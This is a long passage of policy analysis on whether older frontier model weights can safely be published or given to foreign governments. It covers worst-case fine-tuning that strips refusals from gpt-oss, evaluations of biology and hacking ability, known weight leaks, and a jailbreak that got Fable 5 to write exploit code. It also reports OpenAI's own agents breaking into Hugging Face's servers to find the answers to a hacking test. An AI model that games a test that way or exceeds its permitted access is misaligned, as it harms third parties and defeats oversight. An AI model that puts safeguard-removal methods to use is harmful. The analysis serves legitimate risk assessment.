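OpenAI's 2025 judgement rests partly on a study of what an attacker could do with a model's weights. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the company had its own researchers try to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and over a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained one version to be good at biology and another at hacking.

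They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier and rated below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and lost on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model, with a web browser. The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

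The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. Neither the altered model nor o3 succeeded without hints in any of five simulated networks, four of them easy. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which training on hacking problems did not fix. From repeated trials, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

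Releasing gpt-oss was similar to releasing an older frontier model. It was about as capable as OpenAI's closed models from the previous spring, and OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 two days later. The study supports the view that a lag of about four months was safe in August 2025, because frontier models were below OpenAI's High capability threshold for hacking and o3 was below it for biology. A model four months behind today's frontier exceeds both thresholds, so the same lag would no longer be safe.

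Open models have also improved since then. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a whole network attack once in ten attempts. The governments and OpenAI used different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, in eleven months the best open models went from failing on mostly easy networks to occasionally finishing a hard one.

The biological evidence for newer models comes from small trials with highly trained people. Anthropic's chemical weapons test of Mythos 5 was similar, with ten chemists who had PhDs. Seven used a version of the model without safeguards, and three had only the internet. The model gave significant help compared with the internet alone, and the ratings clustered around "moderate", meaning it had replaced some expertise the chemists lacked. It also made arithmetic mistakes, lost constraints during long sessions, and presented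 invented quantities with the same confidence as real ones. The resulting plans were plausible on paper, but scaling them up would still have taken trained chemists.

The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from a harmless task. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on this fungus or on resistance to it, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such a plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

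Anthropic thinks the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams are too few to be sure. Generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance alone. No team did the task without AI, so the time saved is only an estimate.

These trials also tested people with much more expertise than CB-1 describes. A chemist with a PhD can notice that the model has invented a number, while someone with an undergraduate degree may not. Anthropic found that the model helped people more if they already knew more, which suggests that results from PhDs overstate what a novice would gain. The company says it can't be fully confident that Mythos 5 passes CB-1, but it treats the model as if it does as a precaution.

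Better tests would reduce this uncertainty, but they have been slow to arrive. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment posted on LessWrong, criticises Anthropic's dependence on trials that need many people to run. It dates the newest automated test for CB-2 to May 2026, three months before Mythos 5.1 came out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a company that sells hosted access can correct a mistaken judgement by tightening its filters, while a donor can't do so after handing over the weights.

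### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is the harm people could do with it, and the marginal risk of releasing it is the harm the release adds to what they can already do. Releasing a dangerous model may add little risk if people already have another that is just as dangerous. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss to be small, partly because its abilities were limited and partly because other open models scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

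Marginal risk suits a single decision but can mislead over a series of them. Suppose every developer agrees to publish only models that are at most 5% more capable than the best open one. Each release would look minor, but twelve releases at that limit would make the best open model about 80% more capable than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. A donor that regularly published its previous generation could fall into this pattern, because each release would become part of the baseline for the next.

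The baseline is also hard to measure. Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing open models the hostile training they gave gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get from those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

Giving a model to a rival government adds less danger the more likely that government is to steal it anyway. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without its safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority. A transfer would still help the rival, because theft takes time and may fail.

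Greenblatt expects that publishing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year than if nobody published such models and the closed ones had good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks publishing such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would require a rise of about 0.33 points.

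The figure depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows. One commenter on the post objected that terrorists already have cheap ways to kill many people and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that would-be bioterrorists are few, but replied that a handful of competent attempts would be enough to produce such low probabilities. The estimate also describes the first such models to become public. If an open model had already passed the threshold, publishing an equally capable one would add far fewer deaths.

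Greenblatt values the expected loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. Yet Greenblatt does not think people worried about AI takeover should campaign against such releases, because open weights would let outside researchers study powerful models and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of AI systems taking control from humanity at roughly 30% and expects both effects to lower it. Greenblatt also expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people, or about 1.6 billion, so cutting that toll by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of the extra deaths.

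With numbers like these, almost any reduction in takeover risk justifies publishing, so the argument depends on whether open weights reduce that risk at all. Greenblatt considers the benefit uncertain and notes that open weights could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Another commenter pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the largest DeepSeek models and mostly worked with small ones, which would be safer to publish.

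Greenblatt thinks open release is probably harmful overall once models can significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, though with less confidence than for models that speed up AI research itself. Anthropic's assessment puts Mythos 5 at or close to the biological weapons threshold. Greenblatt's argument could have justified publishing a frontier model from 2025, but it gives little support to publishing Mythos 5, even now that newer models have replaced it. It gives even less support to a targeted transfer, because outside researchers and the public would not get the model.

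In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Brooks points out that many parties besides a model's developer can prevent harm, such as security companies that fix flaws and DNA suppliers that control what they sell. Brooks also objects to publishing only models that trail the frontier, because everyone else would have to rent essential technology from a few companies. By Brooks's count, developers had already shared about 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, many of them adapted to uses the original company would never have served.

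Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is no longer a safe assumption after the hacking results for Mythos and Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5. Brooks's demand for evidence is easier to defend, since the biological trials are small and none of those for Mythos 5 tested novices. Brooks would accept a requirement for outside testing before release, and Amodei wants such testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Under either policy, a donor would judge an older model by its test results rather than its age.

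### Whether a donor can remove the dangerous part

Sharing the useful parts of an old model while keeping back the rest is harder than the existence of Fable 5 suggests. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, and its filters are separate from those weights, so handing over the weights of Fable 5 would mean handing over Mythos 5.

Keeping a dangerous skill out of a model's weights works better than trying to remove it later. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues call one of the most durable defences available. In the studies they review, models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to retrain them for harm far better than models patched afterwards, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks. Methods that try to make a finished model forget something tend to hide the knowledge rather than erase it, and a little further training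 can bring it back.

Moonshot's experience shows how little filtering training data can do to limit a model's hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking draws on programming, planning and persistence, which developers want their models to have. Anthropic likewise attributes Opus 5's hacking ability to general progress.

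Filtering may be more promising for biology, because making a weapon depends more on specialised facts that a model could do without. But the early evidence is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological material in the training data for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving is a mild form of filtering, so this doesn't show that stricter filtering would fail. A more serious difficulty is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool, as Tse and colleagues note. Greenblatt guesses that filtering out virology data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, which would still leave 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year on Greenblatt's figures.

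Filtering also can't remove data from a model that has already been trained, and training a filtered replacement could cost as much as the original. Modular training might avoid this by steering hazardous knowledge into a separate part of the network, which the donor can later leave out of the copies it shares. Amodei mentions recent work on such methods by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. The donor would have to plan for modular training at least one generation ahead. It would probably work better for virology than for hacking, because hacking builds on ordinary programming ability and so is hard to confine to one part of a network.

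For models that already exist, a simpler choice is to share one that never had the dangerous skill, such as Sonnet 5 instead of Mythos 5. But it is hard to find one that anybody wants, because its hacking and biology skills must stay below the thresholds while its other abilities beat those of a free model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model already scores 81% on a hacking test, even after Moonshot tried to make it worse at hacking.

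## Who ends up with the model

If a donor can't remove an older model's dangerous skills, its main remaining protection is to control who gets the weights. It loses that control as soon as it releases the model publicly. If it gives the weights to only one government, it keeps control at first, but criminals or terrorists can still get them if someone steals, leaks or shares them.

### After a public release

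Most developers publish weights through Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models and datasets. Users copy the files to their own machines, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and post altered versions. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability in its model can delete the model's page, but users keep their copies. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that this helps only if the people running the model install it, and an attacker has no reason to.

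The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so it can't spot patterns of abuse or trace an attack to a user. Some developers hide a statistical watermark in the model's text, or a fingerprint in the weights that would identify altered copies, but these marks are harder to preserve once users control the software. The developer is left with indirect evidence, such as the altered versions that people post publicly and the ways customers abuse similar hosted models. The evidence from hosted models has a large gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's records of misuse cover only Anthropic's own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid the company's monitoring.

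Refusals don't last long either. OpenAI's researchers trained them out of gpt-oss almost completely, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can be enough, and that an attacker can get the model to write them. Training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Honest users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it on harmless data.

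Tse and colleagues describe four groups of users, from ordinary people who run a model as they find it to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Few of them need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a capable team can do it once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

### Who can run a very large model

Size is the main remaining practical barrier. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 26 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it uses only 104 billion of them for each fragment of text, because it selects only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, at a time. This cuts the calculation to under 4% of what the full network would need. It saves little memory, because the next fragment may need different experts and all of them have to be ready.

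At half a byte per weight, the model should take up 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack found the download was about 1.56 terabytes, partly because the compressed format stores extra scaling numbers. No home computer has that much fast memory. But in Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, one user describes running the model on two machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, which together hold about 2.3 terabytes. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the chip-rental company Vast.ai, says one machine with eight newer B300 chips is enough.

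Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use, according to the cloud company Northflank. That advice is for businesses serving many customers at once, so an attacker running the model only for its own use could use fewer.

Renting makes the smaller set-ups affordable. At an assumed price of $4 an hour per chip, sixteen chips cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. That would stop most hobbyists from running the model for long, but not a criminal gang that expects a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars. The rental company can check a customer's identity and close the account, though it would not normally read what the customer's model writes.

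People who can't run the model themselves can pay a company to host it for them. Thunder Compute, another rental company, lists a price of $3 per million fragments of text sent to the model and $15 per million fragments it writes. At those prices, a hacking attempt that used 20 million fragments of input and 2 million of output would cost $90. A host can refuse such work, but when weights are public, anyone with enough chips can become a host, so a customer refused by one host can look for a less careful host.

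Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them both take expertise and a lot of computing power. This is more convincing for retraining, which needs considerably more memory than running and people who know how to spread the work over many machines. But only one group has to retrain a model and share it, and then everyone else only has to pay to rent chips.

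### What attackers do with open models

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defending against hackers, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) covers attacks run with what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a language model plan an attack, run hacking tools, read the results and decide what to try next. Security professionals built these programs to test their clients' defences.

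In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the agency says attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) identifies Artex as the most prominent framework. Artex was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

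AI made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the agency did not find that it had given attackers new methods. The weaknesses were already known, and organisations could have prevented nearly all of the attacks with standard precautions. The frameworks also make a lot of noise on a network, which helps defenders notice them, although later versions may be quieter.

It is hard to say how much of the rise is due to open weights, because neither news report counts the attacks or separates those using open models from those using resold access. The rise is also recent. Experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws that AI was uncovering at the start of November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Victims may have reported the autumn's incidents late, or the two statements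 may be based on different measures.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the American security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many get by with old open models such as China's DeepSeek, Johnson reports, because the safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and ask again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within ninety minutes it had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert its own commands into a database, a type of flaw programmers have known about for decades.

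Attackers do use models well behind the frontier, so an old model can still be useful to them. But they already have such models, and another of the same strength from a donor would give them little. A stronger one could let them break into better-defended targets. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model from January 2026, which found it competitive with the American frontier on structured hacking tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. Kimi K3 showed a similar weakness in July, when it failed every attempt to take over Chrome. A leaked Mythos model could make up for this weakness in the models attackers already have.

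### How restricted models have escaped before

The weights of two restricted models have leaked. One was Meta's language model LLaMA, whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of the files to each other. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but a torrent has no central copy to remove, and the weights stayed in circulation.

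The other leak involved an older model. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and its answers closely resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of one of the company's old models. A watermark may help a company identify who leaked a file, but it can't stop anyone from using the file.

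Outsiders gained hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview but not its weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the group found the model by guessing its web address. Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity work.

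Anthropic could end this access by closing an account or changing a setting, which neither Meta nor Mistral could do. The Mythos intruders could keep the answers they had collected, but not the model. Still, two weeks with a strong hacking model could have been enough for the group to do serious harm if it had wanted to.

In the Mistral and Mythos cases, the weak point was an organisation that worked with the developer. A donor that transfers weights faces the same problem, because the weights are then only as safe as the less secure side keeps them. Models have probably been leaked or stolen more often than the known cases indicate. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because someone posted the files, but a spy agency that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

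### How a model could escape from a rival government

A rival government can keep the file on a military network and imprison anyone who copies it, so a leak by an enthusiastic employee is less likely than at a French company's customer. But a government also attracts more determined thieves, including other states' intelligence services.

The file's size gives some protection against theft over a network. Sending 1.56 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours, and a security team that watches outgoing traffic could notice. The size does not protect against someone who copies the file to a drive and walks out with it. An intruder inside the network can also send the file slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic.

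AI is making such intrusions easier. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems through a rigged dataset, collected passwords and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found that they had reached some internal datasets but had not tampered with its public models. The agents were OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they were looking for the answers to a hacking test and did in hours what would take a skilled human weeks. A thief could use similar agents to look for model weights.

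The recipient might also give the model to groups that fight or hack on its behalf, though there seems to be no public case of a state doing this with AI weights. A cautious state would have little need to, since it could run the model itself and give the groups the results, such as a working attack on a particular company's software. The groups would then gain some of the model's abilities without having the weights, and the donor would find it very hard to tell where those abilities came from. Sharing the weights would also be riskier for the recipient, because a group that changed sides could use the model against it.

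The recipient could also deliberately publish the file. It would lose no advantage over the donor, which already has the model. Publication could hurt the American company that sells access to the model and win goodwill in countries that could not otherwise afford it. But the recipient would lose its advantage over everyone else, give the model to its own criminals and its other rivals, and be unlikely to get another. These drawbacks are greater for a model that can help make a biological weapon than for one that is only good at programming.

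The recipient could spread much of the model's ability less openly through distillation, by training a new model to imitate it and publishing the result as its own work. The new model's weights would not match the donor's, so comparing the files would not prove where it came from. Distillation also works with hosted access. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei says that many of the companies distilling American models on an industrial scale publish open-weight models, and that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. If that is right, some abilities of hosted American models have already reached the public through downloadable Chinese models. Amodei is not a neutral source, because his company sells the models in question and wants the government to act against distillation.

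### The odds of containing a transferred model

Nobody knows how often a government would lose control of a model's weights, but an assumed rate shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of holders and years. If each holder has the same independent chance *p* of a leak each year, the probability that *n* holders all avoid a leak for *t* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. If *p* is 10%, one holder has an 81% chance (0.9²) of keeping the weights contained for two years. The chance that ten holders all do so is about 12% (0.9²⁰).

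| Assumed chance of a leak per holder each year | One holder, after two years | Three holders | Ten holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% contained | 89% | 67% |
| 5% | 90% | 74% | 36% |
| 10% | 81% | 53% | 12% |

Real leaks may not be independent. Ten governments that install the same faulty software could all lose the file in the same week. If the ten always leaked together or not at all, the chance of containment would be 81%, the same as for one government. If their leaks were only partly linked, the chance would be between 12% and 81%.

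Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose the donor thinks the yearly risk of a leak is equally likely to be 2% for every recipient or 18% for every recipient. The average is still 10%, but the chance that all ten recipients prevent a leak for two years rises to 34%, which still leaves a leak more likely than not. Nearly all of that 34% comes from the case in which the risk is 2%.

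A donor also has less control over the number of holders than over the number of recipients. A government that wants its ministries, state banks and armed forces to run the model offline has to give each of them a copy, or at least connect them to a shared machine. If it makes ten copies and guards them separately, the donor should use the column for ten holders, even though it gave the model to only one recipient. The donor could ask the government to keep one copy at one site, but that would remove much of the reason for wanting the weights.

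The secret may not need to last two years, because a leak gives the public something new only while the model is better than any free one. With the seven-month gap and three-month lag used earlier, that is about four months. If each holder has a 10% yearly risk of a leak, the chance of getting through those four months without one is 97% with one holder and 70% with ten. The period would be longer for a model with an unusual skill that open models are slow to copy. If a donor waits until free models have caught up, it no longer has to worry about leaks to criminals, but keeping the model from the public no longer achieves anything.

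### Whether wide access helps defenders

Publishing a model would also give it to hospitals, software companies and bank security teams, and supporters of open weights argue that they need it. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by 25 companies and organisations in July 2026, makes this case. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, whose analyst later described attackers using DeepSeek.

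The letter's signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open weights let many teams look for flaws at once. The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, because those models can also fail or be breached. Many signatories sell the chips that open models run on, or publish such models themselves, so they would gain from the policy they recommend.

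Defenders cannot always rely on hosted models. When Hugging Face investigated its own break-in, it had records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders and needed AI to work out what they had touched and which actions were decoys. It first sent the records to leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

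Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the records never left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It also says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from having their own copy of a capable model, but weaker evidence for publishing older American models, because GLM-5.2 was already free and worked. Providers could also have solved part of the problem by giving vetted security teams accounts with looser filters, though the passwords would still have gone to an outside company. Small organisations may struggle to copy what Hugging Face did. In the comments under its disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller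 model would be enough for people without expensive servers, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small desktop AI machines.

Even with equal access, attackers may be able to do more with a model than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an agent try a thousand things and lose nothing if most of them fail, but a defender who lets an agent change live systems may shut down a hospital's records by mistake. Repairing flaws can also disrupt systems, and Johnson reports that American policymakers are looking into outages that seem to stem partly from the rush to fix flaws that AI has found.

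The balance could shift as defenders work through the backlog. In November, the head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the core of the Linux operating system had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the dead wood. Wide access could therefore plausibly weaken cybersecurity at first and strengthen it later, provided organisations install the fixes.

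In replying to the letter, Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and competition, and says that Anthropic has never called for a ban on them. But Amodei rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it at least as likely to help attackers more. The main example is biology, because a software company can send a fix to a billion phones overnight, but vaccines take a long time to make and distribute. Anthropic sells closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in the answer, but that doesn't affect the point about vaccines.

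Defenders are worse off after a leak than after a planned release of the same model. A developer that plans to publish a model can give defenders a head start. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 by letting vetted security partners test it before anyone else could use it. A leak comes without warning, and a hospital or bank is unlikely to run a stolen model that its lawyers have not approved, while criminals would not hesitate to use it. If a targeted transfer leaks while the model is still more capable than free ones, attackers get most of what a public release would have given them, but legitimate defenders get much less.

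## What conditions can be attached and whether access can be withdrawn

A donor worried about leaks will want rules for how the recipient stores and uses the model, and a way to stop a recipient that breaks them. How much control the donor can have depends on where the weights are stored.

| Arrangement | What the donor can see | What it can enforce by technical means | Off switch | How a determined state escapes |
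|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Every question and answer | Filters, usage limits, closed accounts | Yes, within hours | Hidden accounts, bypassed filters, distillation |
| Weights locked to hardware | Which machines are running the model | Filters and time limits inside approved software | Yes, while the lock holds | Breaking the lock on one machine |
| Bare weights under an agreement | Whatever the recipient chooses to show | Nothing | No | A secret copy |
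| Public licence | Whatever users choose to publish | Nothing | No | Ignoring the licence |

### Hosted access

A provider handles every request to a hosted model, so it can attach conditions to each one. Anthropic does this on Fable 5 with filters called classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets past the classifiers by rewording a request will therefore usually get an answer only to one of these requests, and will need a much better method to get anything dangerous.

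Anthropic most fears a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. By the end of June 2026 nobody had found one for Fable 5, though the company thinks someone eventually will. As a second defence, it keeps a 30-day record of traffic. An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and an investigator who can read a month of them is more likely to recognise the project.

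A donor could use the same tools to give a foreign health ministry help with medicine, cap the number of questions it asks, and block everything about hacking. But a state that disliked these limits could open other accounts through front companies, or buy access from the unauthorised resellers that British officials have seen attackers use. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* mentions reports that American officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5 by June. A state could also collect answers for distillation while it had access, and it would keep them after its accounts were closed.

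### The order of June 2026

The best evidence on switching off a hosted model comes from the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, used prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about the findings.

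On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to give either model to anyone outside the United States or to foreign nationals inside it, including its own employees. Permanent residents did not count as foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

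Anthropic cut off everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot. Foreigners could also reach the models without an Anthropic account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, notes that many companies build the models into their own sales or programming tools, which automatically send requests for whoever is using them. Within hours, Anthropic disabled a product that it says hundreds of millions of people could use. A donor hosting a model for one foreign government could avoid this problem by giving that government separate accounts, or even separate servers, and closing only those.

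The order covered only the two newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that all the company's other models would keep working, and many customers presumably switched to Opus 4.8. The US government was therefore willing, at least that week, to let foreigners keep using an older frontier model through a hosted service.

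The two sides disagreed about whether the danger was real. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also write the same demonstration. If those tests were sound, the order withheld very little, since a user in Shanghai could get the same help by downloading Kimi K2.7 for free.

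Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to measure how serious a jailbreak is, because no agreed one existed. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. A donor that wanted to reserve the right to cut off a rival would need a similar measure in the agreement, because otherwise the rival could reasonably fear being cut off on a pretext.

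On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Engadget, citing the news site Semafor, put the list at more than 100 American companies and agencies. The same day, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

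Access to the strongest models has stayed uneven since. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's September launch, although comparable American organisations received it. That month the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it could not get Mythos 5.1. This is one of the few times a foreign public body has received a restricted frontier model just after a newer version replaced it. But the EU is an ally, and nothing suggests that ENISA received the weights.

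The June order shows that a provider can withdraw hosted access to a current model worldwide in a few hours. No customer held the weights of either model, so the order is not evidence about whether a donor can withdraw access to weights it has already handed over.

### What an off switch costs the donor

A recipient that can lose access to a model overnight has reason not to depend on it. America's allies learned this in June, some of them just after the US government had offered them more access.

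Japan had arranged its access with the US government. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 12 May. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* reports that Katayama later said Bessent had described plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access to Mythos within two weeks. *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) cites a source who told Reuters that those companies would include the country's three largest banks. Neither article confirms that access began. A month later, the order barring foreigners from Mythos 5 made no exception for Japan.

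Britain asked for an exemption and apparently failed to get one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House, and that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. That unnamed source is the only evidence of a refusal, but later events are consistent with it. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials expected to lift the restriction for everybody or nobody, and Britain got Fable 5 back on the same day as the rest of the world. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work had meanwhile lost it without warning.

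The European Union won an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, Emmanuel Macron led talks on a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, says that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify".

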